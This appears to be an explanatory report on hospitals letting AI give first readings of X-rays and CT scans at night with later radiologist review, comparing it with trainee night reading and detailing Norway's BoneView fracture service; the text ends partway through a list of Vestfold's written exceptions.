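# AI reading of medical scans at night and under heavy workload, with periodic checks by radiologists

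## What does it mean for AI to read scans under periodic supervision?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and computed tomography (CT) scans, which show the body in cross-section. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now detect fractures, bleeding, tumours and collapsed lungs on many of these images. Usually a radiologist still reads every scan and treats the software's output as advice. Under periodic supervision, which some hospitals and screening programmes use, the AI's reading takes effect before any radiologist has looked at the scan, and a radiologist later checks the readings at intervals or by sample. Hospitals use it mostly at night, when no radiologist is on site, and where scans arrive faster than the staff can read them.

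### From request to treatment

Suppose a man falls at home and reaches an emergency department at two in the morning with chest pain. The emergency doctor requests a chest X-ray and writes down why. A radiographer, who operates the scanner, takes the image, which goes into the hospital's digital archive and joins a radiologist's queue. Someone then makes a preliminary reading, a first interpretation that the doctor uses right away to treat the man or send him home. This person is often a radiologist during the day, but at night it may be a trainee, a radiologist working remotely, or the emergency doctor alone. Later a radiologist signs the final report, which becomes the permanent record. If it contradicts the preliminary reading, the hospital has to change the man's treatment or call him back.

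The radiologist normally acts at the preliminary reading, the final report, or both. For CT and other complex scans, the radiologist often also vets the request beforehand. The final report does more than list findings. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even when the chest X-ray is normal. Software that works from the image alone cannot take that history into account.

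AI can enter this sequence at almost any stage. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, lists image acquisition, triage, ordering of the queue, interpretation and reporting. Triage software, which moves suspicious scans up the queue but has no authority to give a diagnosis, changes the sequence least. In one hospital deployment that the review describes, it cut the average wait for a report on CT scans showing a clot in the lungs from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. But triage software only helps if a radiologist is working through the queue, so it would do little for the man with chest pain at a hospital where nobody will open the queue until eight.

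### Moving the radiologist to a later point

Under delayed full review, a radiologist still reads every scan, but later, usually on the next shift. The emergency doctor acts on the AI's result before then, as in a Norwegian fracture service that sends patients home before a radiologist has looked at their scans. A patient whose fracture the AI missed may walk on it overnight, and one with a false alarm may leave in a cast he does not need. How much these errors matter depends on whether the hospital can reach the patient in the morning and on the condition, since a wrist fracture can generally wait some hours but a bleed in the brain may not.

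The value of the delayed reading also depends on how independent it is of the AI's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have overruled it. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), that fatigue and short staffing can make it worse, and those are the conditions in which hospitals want AI to help read scans. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. A radiologist who checks scans in the morning with the AI's answers already on the screen may catch fewer errors than one who reads them without seeing those answers.

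Sampled audit is a way to supervise autonomous reporting, in which the AI issues the report and no radiologist reads that scan. Nash and colleagues outline such a scheme for chest X-rays, which make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging. The AI would report the films it classes as normal, and radiologists would read the rest, along with a random sample of those the AI reported. The referring doctor could ask for a radiologist's opinion on any film. Hospitals ordinarily find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists taking part in the reporting. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports could replace these audits, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

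Under periodic supervision, the referring doctor, perhaps a general practitioner, receives a finished report, and most patients' scans are not read again. If the hospital re-reads 5% of the films the AI reported as normal, a missed tumour has a one in twenty chance of a second look. Otherwise it is found when symptoms persist, when someone orders another scan, or when the doctor doubts the report. An audit of this size can reveal a problem with the AI, which protects later patients but does much less for those whose scans have already been reported. In Europe, the company Oxipit already has a CE mark, the European marketing authorisation, for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality.

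Automatic monitoring with reversion replaces the routine re-reading with software. The hospital tracks signals from the AI and switches the site back to full reading by radiologists when they leave set limits. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes signals that can be computed before anyone knows the true diagnosis. The proposed system tracks whether the incoming images and the AI's outputs stay stable over time, and how far the AI's predictions have moved from those it made when the hospital first switched it on. Estimates of the AI's uncertainty help decide which cases staff should review first.

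One measure they use for that movement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Write *P* for the distribution of the AI's results in the baseline period, *Q* for the distribution this week and *M* for the average of the two. The divergence is then

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the AI called 10% of one scanner's images abnormal in the baseline period and 30% this week, the divergence is about 0.05. The hospital decides beforehand what value sets off an alert.

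In one example, a scanner had a software update in week 6, its divergence crossed the limit in week 7, and in week 8 staff paused the AI for that scanner while they fixed a fault in how its images were prepared. By week 10 the AI was back in use and the scores were normal. The monitoring worked, but more than a few days passed between the update and the pause. The AI was triage software, so a wrong output affected the order of the queue. If it had been issuing preliminary readings, doctors would have kept acting on them during that time.

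Divergence measures change rather than error. An AI that has missed the same kind of small tumour since its first day will show no rise in divergence because of it. A bad flu season can trigger an alert even when the software is working properly, so the researchers look for the cause of each alert. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained tool that signals in real time when confidence in a reading is low. If a hospital holds those scans for a human to read, it can stop some errors from reaching the patient, but not those made with high confidence.

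### Measuring the AI's errors

All three arrangements leave some wrong readings uncorrected for a while, so the error rate matters a lot. The AI typically gives each scan a score and calls the scan abnormal if the score is above a set level, known as the operating threshold. The table shows results for 100 invented scans, 20 of them abnormal, using the same software at two thresholds.

| Operating threshold | 20 abnormal scans | 80 normal scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
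|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 17 caught, 3 missed | 72 cleared, 8 false alarms | 17/20 = 85% | 72/80 = 90% | 72/75 = 96% |
| Lower | 19 caught, 1 missed | 40 cleared, 40 false alarms | 19/20 = 95% | 40/80 = 50% | 40/41 = 98% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the AI calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal scans that it calls normal. Negative predictive value is the share of its "normal" results that are correct, and it matters most to a patient who has just received a normal result. A miss is an abnormal scan that the AI calls normal.

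Lowering the threshold in this example removes two misses and adds 32 false alarms. It also saves less labour, because radiologists who skip whatever the AI clears would skip 41 scans instead of 75. Published results show the same trade-off. Nash and colleagues cite studies of chest X-rays in which thresholds suited to autonomous reporting gave sensitivities above 99% with specificities of 28% to 67%. The AI would therefore clear 28 to 67 of every 100 normal films, and a radiologist would still have to read the rest.

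Negative predictive value is easy to misread because it depends on how common the disease is. If six in every 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer, software that called every mammogram normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.4% and a sensitivity of zero. Auditing a sample of cleared scans provides an estimate of negative predictive value only. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital also needs to know what radiologists found on the scans that the AI flagged.

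Radiologists also have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Some studies count old scars and harmless anatomical variants as abnormal, while others accept such minor findings as "unremarkable". Two products with the same advertised sensitivity may therefore be sorting scans by different definitions of normal, and Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

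### A scale of human oversight

Venugopal and colleagues describe five positions that a human can occupy: in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. The positions differ in how much work humans do to check the AI. Less checking gives the AI more autonomy but increases the risk.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines two of the terms fairly precisely. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews the AI's output and decides whether to use it. With a human on the loop, the AI starts an action without prior review, and staff oversee it by taking over cases that meet set criteria for uncertainty and reviewing selected actions soon after they occur. The other labels are looser. "Parallel loop" suggests that human and AI read the same scan separately and someone compares the answers. "Over the loop" suggests that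 people set the rules and watch overall performance without reviewing individual cases. "Out of the loop" suggests that the AI runs without human oversight.

Delayed full review is a form of on-the-loop oversight, and it comes close to a parallel loop when the radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer. Sampled audit is also on the loop for the hospital, because staff review selected reports, but for a patient whose scan nobody selected, the human is out of the loop. Automatic monitoring with reversion looks most like over-the-loop oversight, since staff respond to weekly statistics. However, Venugopal and colleagues class their own monitoring system as on the loop and recommend that position as pragmatic for high-stakes imaging.

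"On the loop" can thus describe both a hospital where a radiologist has read every scan by mid-morning and one where radiologists never read most scans. A patient or regulator cannot tell from the label alone which arrangement a hospital uses.

### Why nights and heavy workloads drive the practice

The UK is short of 2,313 full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists, 32% of the number it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030. The consultant workforce grew by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while complex imaging in England, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 9% over the latest financial year. More than a million studies missed the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25, and nearly half a million of those were complex scans.

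Emergency departments, which stay open at night, generated 34% of England's CT scans in 2024/25, up from 25% in 2018/19. Night cover is also hard to staff because a radiologist alone on call has to read scans of any part of the body, and only 4% of permanent consultants are generalists. Staffing shortfalls are worst in small acute hospitals, where they average 43%, compared with 30% in teaching hospitals.

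Hospital staff report only 62% of CT scans within their contracted hours, and hospitals already pay for the rest to be reported through overtime or by outside companies. Overtime, outsourcing and temporary doctors together cost £362 million in 2025, more than the salaries of enough consultants to fill the shortage would have cost. The Royal College of Radiologists would rather train more radiologists and cut unnecessary scans. It notes that CT scans from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 while attendances per head stayed level, and suspects that some of these scans are done instead of a physical examination or getting a senior doctor's opinion.

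Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* reports that in the United States, the average time from scan to interpretation rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023 for patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. For CT, it more than quadrupled. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports a further overall rise of 27% in 2024, while Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 33.4%, with a much steeper increase for X-rays (35.4%) than for CT (11.6%). These figures are for outpatient scans, so they show a workforce under pressure but are little direct evidence about emergency departments at night.

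On current projections, the US shortage of radiologists will continue but not get much worse. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of practising US radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The American College of Radiology cites a federal projection that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. The College's affiliated institute expects the workforce to grow by 20.9% by 2055 if doctors keep leaving at the present rate, and imaging to grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT.

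AI that works alongside a radiologist has so far done little to reduce the radiologist's workload. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly all the others said it had made no difference. Some of these tools were new when the College asked, and their benefits may come later. But a radiologist who must read every scan and also check the AI's interpretation can save little time. Sampled audit reduces the number of scans that radiologists must read. Delayed full review still requires them to read every scan, but it gives the hospital an answer at night before the radiologist arrives.

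## How were nights covered before AI, and how safe was that?

Since before AI, American teaching hospitals have had trainee radiologists give the first reading of scans at night, with full review delayed until morning. Some hospitals now use software for that first reading. The trainees' error rates, and the harm their errors caused before morning, are the obvious standard for judging AI at night.

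### Trainees at night, senior radiologists in the morning

A trainee reads scans alone overnight, and a senior radiologist reviews each reading, usually the next morning. This practice goes back to the first American training programmes in the 1930s, according to vRad, a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals. Bruno, Duncan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Overnight Resident versus 24-hour Attending Radiologist Coverage in Academic Medical Centers* that the morning reviewer is often a specialist in the relevant part of the body. The second reading is therefore often more expert than any the hospital could have provided at night.

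Many hospitals still have trainees read scans alone at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) cites surveys in which 38% to 43% of institutions did this with children's scans for at least part of the night.

One of the largest studies covers 416,413 scans that trainees read on their own between 2009 and 2013 for a US county hospital with a large emergency department. Health Imaging's *Radiology resident discrepancy rates low, improve over time* reports that 1.7% of the readings had a major discrepancy, meaning a serious difference between the trainee's report and the senior radiologist's. The rate was 0.6% for ultrasound, 1.4% for X-rays, 2.4% for CT and 3.7% for MRI. The researchers judged that 0.2% of the readings had a significant negative effect on the patient's care, which comes to nearly four cases a week at this hospital. Diagnostic Imaging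 reports that another US study, of 153,420 after-hours scans, found an overall discrepancy rate of 1.4%.

A much smaller British study found more errors. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared trainees' overnight readings of 993 CT and MRI scans in Nottingham with the consultants' reports from the following morning. The consultants changed 144 of the readings (14.5%). Of these discrepancies, 88 were minor, 38 could have affected the patient's immediate treatment but were unlikely to cause lasting harm, and 18 (1.8% of all scans) were critical errors that might have affected the patient's long-term outcome. In total, 5.6% of the scans, or two or three a night, had an error that could have changed treatment. In four out of five of these cases, the trainee had not mentioned the finding. A single trainee graded all the discrepancies,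 and another grader might have graded some differently.

An overnight error can reach the patient quickly. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* gives the example of a patient with a headache who goes home after a trainee reads the CT scan as normal. The final reading, up to 36 hours later, shows a bleed. Dean and colleagues looked for such harm by checking patients' records two years after the discrepant reports. They found none documented, even among the 18 critical errors. They think prompt correction in the morning may explain this, but they cannot prove it because every patient in the study had the morning review.

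### Remote readers

Smaller hospitals often cannot afford a radiologist on site all night, and many pay for remote reading (teleradiology). In the usual arrangement, according to Radiology Today, a radiologist elsewhere sends a preliminary report on whatever the emergency department needs to treat at once, and an on-site radiologist writes the final report the next day. The remote reader often has no access to the patient's earlier scans.

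Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, compared the accuracy of in-house and remote reporting. At a German university hospital, the same 20 radiologists read after-hours CT scans from their own hospital and from eight smaller ones. Trainees wrote 69% of the reports. For their own hospital's patients, the readers could open earlier scans and medical records. For the others, they had a written request and could speak to the referring doctor. The next day's review led to clinically important changes in 6.1% of 5,509 in-house reports and 5.8% of 1,700 remote ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded reports that someone had edited before the review, and this happened more often in-house.

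*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found major discrepancies in only 0.14% of 5,883,980 scans read by specialists at one American remote-reading company. This is about a fortieth of the German rate, but I doubt that skill explains most of the gap.

In Germany, two senior radiologists graded every change between the preliminary and final reports. The company's records probably contain only the disagreements that client hospitals reported or that it found in its own checks. A hospital that wants to compare AI with its night staff has to count errors the same way for both.

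### Senior radiologists around the clock

In 2007, only 10% of the academic departments that answered a survey had a senior radiologist in the building 24 hours a day, according to *24/7/365 in-house radiologist coverage*. Senior cover has become more common since then. Its supporters expected it to make reports more accurate and final reports available sooner.

Bruno and colleagues doubted that accuracy would improve much, since trainees' error rates were already low. They also argued that patients could end up less safe, because when a senior radiologist signs the final report at three in the morning, the hospital generally gives up the second reading and the specialist's review.

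Differences in how studies counted errors weaken the evidence that senior cover reduces them. Diagnostic Imaging's *Around-the-Clock Attendings and Radiologist Residents' Interpretations* (2016) describes a New York study of 29,636 scans that trainees read with a senior radiologist in the building. The discrepancy rate for CT was 0.5%, against 2.4% in earlier research, and for X-rays 0.8%, against 1.4%. But the New York researchers identified errors from the forms used to call patients back to the emergency department, so they would have missed any error that did not lead to a call-back. The earlier figures, which match those from the county hospital, came from comparing trainees' reports with senior radiologists' reports.

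Recalls fell sharply at one hospital after senior radiologists began issuing final reports overnight. In the two comparison years before the change, its emergency department recalled 54 and 61 patients because of their overnight imaging. In the year after, it recalled 7 out of roughly 10,000. Getting the right answer before going home is better for a patient than a phone call the next day. But recalls may also have fallen partly because, without a second reading in the morning, errors that would have led to a recall went unnoticed.

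Seniority may also matter less when radiologists work outside their own field. In *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?*, paediatric radiologists checked 464 on-call examinations of children and judged that 20.2% had been misdiagnosed. General radiologists made more of these errors than trainees and took longer to report.

### Time of night, length of shift and number of scans

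Qualified radiologists also make more errors at night. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis read by 32 radiologists in fellowships, the specialist training that follows residency. Senior colleagues found clinically important errors in 2.0% of the scans read during the day and 3.0% of those read at night. The night rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of an assignment to 3.7% in the second. In Zhou and colleagues' data on remote reading, the major discrepancy rate for advanced scans rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, while the rate for common scans barely changed.

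Other studies find no such effect. A study of 993 scans in Nottingham found no significant pattern in discrepancy rates across the night, although it could easily have missed a moderate one. The rate was 18.5% between two and three in the morning and 7.6% in the following hour. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where seniors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports at night than by day. Radiologists there had a lighter load at night, about 20 reports an hour instead of 26, and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift.

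The end of a long shift looks like a more consistent problem. In a Pennsylvania study of 8,062 preliminary readings, reported by Health Imaging, trainees made significantly more errors in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts. Those two hours, a sixth of the shift, accounted for 29% of the errors, according to *Errors in Radiology*. Working many nights in a row may matter less. In *Resident-faculty overnight discrepancy rates as a function of number of consecutive nights*, the discrepancy rate stayed at about 2% across 8,488 reports, though Peterson, Moore and colleagues had expected trainees to get worse over a week of nights.

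The effect of reading more scans is harder to separate from the effect of working a longer shift. In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Tarek Hanna and colleagues examined 2,922,377 remote readings and found that errors peaked after the tenth hour of work. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 scans, against 68 for all shifts. That gap overstates the effect of a heavy workload, because a radiologist who reads twice as many scans has twice as many chances to make an error. Pace differed less, at about 13 scans an hour on shifts with errors and 11 on shifts without.

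Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoid this difficulty by counting errors per scan. The 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging they studied made 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The rate fell to 2.07 on even busier shifts, which the researchers attribute to how few of those there were. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. They could not adjust for the difficulty of the scans, and their data came from day and evening shifts.

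Some radiologists want binding limits. Health Imaging's *'Time has come' to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports that Frank Lexa, of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, has proposed national workload limits and a maximum shift of 10 hours. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a British guideline from 2012 that allows up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two complex ones, and a Japanese guideline from 2022 that allows four.

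Researchers who reviewed the evidence in 2022 found no scientific basis for any particular limit on how many scans a radiologist reads, so hospitals have no established safe number for a night shift. They accepted that accuracy must suffer at some point as workload rises, but that point varies with the radiologist and the type of scan, and most studies report only group averages. They also warned that if radiologists slow down, either their shifts get longer or scans go unread. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that on-call workload rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020.

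### What carries over to AI

Software gives the same scan the same reading at the start and end of the night, whether the queue holds 20 scans or 200. This removes fatigue as a source of error, which is an advantage over a trainee in the twelfth hour of a shift. It does not reduce errors that occur because a scan is difficult to read.

The trainees' discrepancy rates cannot serve directly as a target for AI, because they count errors per scan, whereas AI studies usually report sensitivity. At the county hospital, the rate was 1.7%, or 17 major discrepancies per 1,000 scans. If 200 of those 1,000 scans were abnormal and all 17 discrepancies were misses, the trainees caught 183 of the 200, a sensitivity of 91.5%. An AI with a sensitivity of 95% would miss only 10, but it would look worse than the trainees if its 95% were compared with their 98.3% agreement with their seniors.

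A trainee on call also has help. The German radiologists could bring in a senior colleague when a case was too difficult for them, and for their own hospital's patients they could agree with the referring doctor to leave a report until morning. AI can mark a reading as uncertain, but this only helps if someone is available to take the case.

A trainee in the hospital can look up the patient's history and talk to the doctor who requested the scan. It is unclear how much accuracy depends on this. The German remote readers did about as well without records or earlier scans, but they still had the written request and knew what the doctor suspected. Storjohann and colleagues cite one study in which missing clinical information did not affect the accuracy of abdominal CT readings, and another in which having that information improved CT reports on suspected strokes. Software that is given only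 the image may be at a greater disadvantage with some scans than with others.

Trainees can learn from the morning's corrections. The German hospital discusses difficult cases in its daily morning rounds. At the US county hospital, the major discrepancy rate was modestly lower for fifth-year trainees (1.5%) than for third-years (1.8%). In the study of 153,420 scans, however, the more senior trainees had slightly more discrepancies, perhaps because they read harder scans.

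A fixed AI model does not learn from corrections. If it overlooks a certain kind of small bleed, it will do so every night in every hospital that uses it until someone changes the model. In Nottingham, 11 trainees shared the 21 nights, so a weakness peculiar to one trainee affected only that trainee's scans. However, a repeated error is easier to recognise as a pattern, and a single update can correct it everywhere. This requires someone to collect and compare corrections from different hospitals.

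The trainees' safety record also comes from a system in which a senior radiologist reviewed practically every scan within hours. It is reasonable evidence that reviewing every scan later is safe, but not that checking only a sample is. If the Nottingham consultants had re-read a random 5% of the overnight scans, they would have found about 3 of the 56 errors that could have changed a patient's treatment.

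## What happens when AI sends patients home and a radiologist checks the next day?

Since 29 August 2023, the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken has used BoneView, a program made by the French company Gleamer, for the first reading of injured patients' X-rays when a fracture is suspected. The program's role is much like that of trainees who work nights in American teaching hospitals. Many patients go home based on its reading, and a radiologist looks at the X-ray on a later shift. The trust serves about 500,000 people through four hospitals and an infirmary. Researchers have followed the service closely, but nobody has published how many patients the trust had to call back.

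### From the X-ray to the way home

*Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes the service before and after the change, based on 65 interviews and the researchers' observations. Patients used to return to the emergency department after their X-ray and wait, often for several hours, for a radiologist to read it. Now the radiographer sends the images, without the patient's name, to a server in Belgium, and the result comes back to the hospital's image archive. Philips, which supplies the platform BoneView runs on, says this takes up to a minute in its customer story *How Vestre Viken Hospital Trust is empowering precision care*. Severinsen and colleagues report one to five minutes, which adds up for a radiographer who takes up to 60 X-rays in a shift.

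BoneView looks for fractures, dislocations, fluid in joints and bone lesions, and sorts each examination into one of three bands. The table includes the monthly share of examinations in each band from November 2023 to March 2025. Vestre Viken presented those shares at a workshop of the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), and they appear in the directorate's *Velkommen til workshop om validering og testing av KI-løsninger* (2025).

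| Result | Confidence score | Share of examinations | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 90% | 35–45% | Goes to the emergency department or orthopaedic staff for treatment |
| Doubtful | 50–90% | 6–8% | Waits for a radiologist to look at the X-ray |
| Negative | Below 50% | 48–58% | Goes home, unless the referring doctor or the radiographer wants a doctor to see them |

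The confidence scores are on the software's own scale and do not give the patient's chance of having a fracture.

A radiologist then reads every X-ray, whatever the result. Philips says this happens on the next available shift, while Severinsen and colleagues say it happens the next day. For its pilot, the trust planned to do this on the next working day, so a patient X-rayed on a Friday night would wait until Monday.

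### Testing BoneView on local patients

Clinicians at Vestre Viken did not trust the supplier's documentation, so the trust tested BoneView on about 1,600 X-rays at Bærum, its first hospital, and about 300 at the others. In the first 634 cases, BoneView had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 91.7%, compared with 92.6% and 97.1% for radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI improves clinical workflows in European hospital system* reports an overall accuracy of 91.3% for the software and 95.2% for the radiologists, citing a 2024 conference talk by Line Tveiten, who led BoneView's introduction at the trust.

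Most of that gap comes from false alarms. About 6% of BoneView's negative results were wrong, compared with 5% of the radiologists'. So for patients sent home, the software was nearly as reliable as the radiologists. These are the trust's own figures. Severinsen and colleagues report that the tests roughly confirmed the supplier's claims, but they did not repeat the tests.

The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93% to 98% with the AI's help, which suggests that the software and the radiologists miss different fractures. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) found the same at a hospital in Budapest. Its radiologists read two weeks of X-rays without AI, and the researchers later ran BoneView on the same images. Of 621 fractures, the radiologists alone found 71, BoneView alone found 63, and both missed only about five.

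This is encouraging for delayed full review, since it implies that a radiologist in the morning would have caught more than nine in ten of the software's misses. The true share is probably lower, because a single radiologist decided from the X-rays what counted as a fracture, and some fractures do not show on an X-ray.

Results from one hospital may not hold at another. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports that the sensitivity of RBfracture, a competing product, for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the others.

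### How the totals grew, and who counted them

Vestre Viken has published running totals since its first months of using BoneView. Early totals appear in the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually* and in SINTEF's *Ability to identify bone fractures tells us something important about AI*.

| Date | Patients examined with AI | Sent home directly | Doctor consultations avoided | Waiting time saved | Reported by |
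|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5,500 | not given | 15 a day | 55 days | Norwegian Centre for E-health Research |
| January 2024 | 10,000 | not given | not given | 115 days | SINTEF |
| December 2024 | 35,000 | 8,500 | 6,000 | 250 days | AuntMinnie |
| February 2026 | 74,000 | not given | 13,800 | 594 days | Philips |

Every figure in the table comes from the hospital or its supplier. The peer-reviewed evaluation by Severinsen and colleagues also reports 55 days of waiting saved, 15 consultations avoided a day and 1,500 patients sent home immediately, all for the first six months. But the trust had already announced the same 55 days and 15 consultations in December 2023, less than four months after the start. Those two figures probably came from the trust, so peer review adds little to their reliability. The evaluation's new evidence comes from interviews about how the work changed.

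The trust did not introduce BoneView as a study. Tveiten told Antonopoulos, for a 2024 article in the Radiological Society of North America's conference newspaper, that staff measured the effects retrospectively. Before BoneView, the four hospitals each handled these patients differently, and the trust has described no comparison group. The number of "avoided" consultations is therefore an estimate of how many would have taken place without the AI.

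The December 2024 figures also show that staff kept discretion over whom to send home. More than half of all results were negative, but only 24% of patients went straight home. The other patients with negative results presumably saw a doctor first, for instance because the referring doctor had asked for it. Tveiten said that patients who might have an injury other than a fracture must have a consultation in the emergency department. The 250 days of waiting saved average about 42 minutes for each of the 8,500 patients. That is useful, but far less than the several hours that Severinsen and colleagues say patients often waited before.

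### Why the radiologists saved no reading time

After five years, the trust had not achieved its main aim of freeing up radiologists' time, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*. Tveiten reported little or no reduction in total reading time.

The main reason is that radiologists still read and report every X-ray. BoneView lets them leave the fracture X-rays until the next day and spend the evening on more complicated cases, and it flags urgent X-rays in their queue. At the Catharina hospital in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, radiographers used to interrupt a radiologist for a quick opinion on X-rays. ICT&health's *AI verkort wachttijden bij onderzoek naar botbreuken* reports that these immediate consultations fell by 70% after the hospital introduced a fracture AI. Radiologists there still report every X-ray afterwards.

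Some of the work moved to the radiographers. They told Severinsen and colleagues that they spent longer on each patient and had more responsibility, without extra training or pay, though many liked the new role. The imaging department also paid for the software, while the emergency department and the patients got most of the benefit. Philips reports 3,100 physician hours freed alongside the number of consultations avoided, which works out at about 13 minutes per consultation, so the figure does not show time saved in radiology.

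To save reading time, radiologists would have to stop reading some of the X-rays. The trust plans two further phases. First, orthopaedic surgeons would treat patients with positive results without a radiologist's report. Later, radiologists would also stop reporting a selection of the negative ones. According to Philips, the trust aims to have 10% of all imaging examinations processed autonomously by 2026 and up to 20% by 2030. The surgeons would have to deal with BoneView's false alarms themselves, and they already see more of them, according to Severinsen's *Implementering av kommersiell KI*. Radiologists at the trust worried that new colleagues who see fewer routine X-rays would not learn to read them well.

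### Missed fractures and patients called back

The main gap in the evidence is that no published source reports how many patients Vestre Viken called back after the radiologist's reading, or what harm the delay did them. Severinsen and colleagues describe the consequences of a missed fracture as minor if the hospital recalls the patient the next day, but they give no count of recalls to support this. The trust should be able to produce one, since every X-ray has both an AI result and a radiologist's report.

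The closest available evidence is a study of 1,052 examinations at Bærum in January 2024, led by Kjetil Gundro Brurberg of Vestre Viken. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* reports that the AI tool BoneView produced 24 false negatives and 77 false positives. Half of the false negatives were on X-rays of the knee and lower leg, though these made up 12% of the examinations. The researchers judged that one of the 24, a finger fracture that needed treatment, might have delayed treatment and had consequences for the patient.

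If the trust's 74,000 patients were all like those at Bærum, BoneView missed something in about 1,700 of them, and about 70 may have had a delay that mattered. The estimate of 70 is very uncertain because it is based on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 390 patients. Bærum was also where the trust had tested the software most thoroughly, and one month in winter may not represent the whole year. Even so, the result fits the trust's view that serious consequences are rare.

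### Decision support that sends patients home

BoneView is authorised only for decision support, so it may not make decisions by itself. Radiologists at Vestre Viken told Severinsen and colleagues that it made too many mistakes to work autonomously. Yet a patient with a negative result can leave the hospital before any doctor has looked at the X-ray. A later section covers the legal question of whether this stays within the authorised use, but it also matters in practice who makes the decision that the software supports.

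The trust says the radiographer makes the decision, using both the image and the AI's result. The Bærum study supports this to some extent. Radiographers overrode BoneView in 204 of the 1,052 examinations, so they were not just passing on its answers. They overrode 33% of its wrong results and 18% of its right ones, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiographers with the AI did better than the AI alone.

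The same figures can also be read less favourably. Radiographers left two-thirds of the software's wrong results unchanged. Most of the results they did override were correct, although some of these overrides may have been sensible, since a patient without a fracture can still need a doctor. The trust did not consult its radiographers before introducing the software, although they became its main users. Staff worried about automation bias. The software does not really support a radiographer's decision if the radiographer lacks the training or time to disagree with it.

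### The written rules at Vestfold and Bergen

Other hospitals have copied the arrangement. By 2025 all four of Norway's health regions were using or introducing BoneView, according to Severinsen. In the Netherlands, ICT&health's *AI BoneView helpt Tergooi bij analyse röntgenbeelden* describes a hospital where radiographers send patients home after a negative result and a radiologist checks later. The Catharina hospital is more cautious, and lets a radiographer skip the immediate call to a radiologist only in certain situations and only when the radiographer's reading matches the AI's.

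The hospital trust in Vestfold, south of Oslo, has put its rules in writing in Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens*, last revised in March 2026. A patient with a negative result goes home with a leaflet for people without a detected fracture, but the rules make several exceptions. Some patients must see staff at the injury clinic, or register at the emergency centre at night, even if BoneView finds nothing:

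- anyone in whom the radiographer suspects a fracture or sees a need for a doctor
- children who may have a broken elbow
- patients with a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist
- patients with a possible thumb injury, or with a tendon injury in the hand

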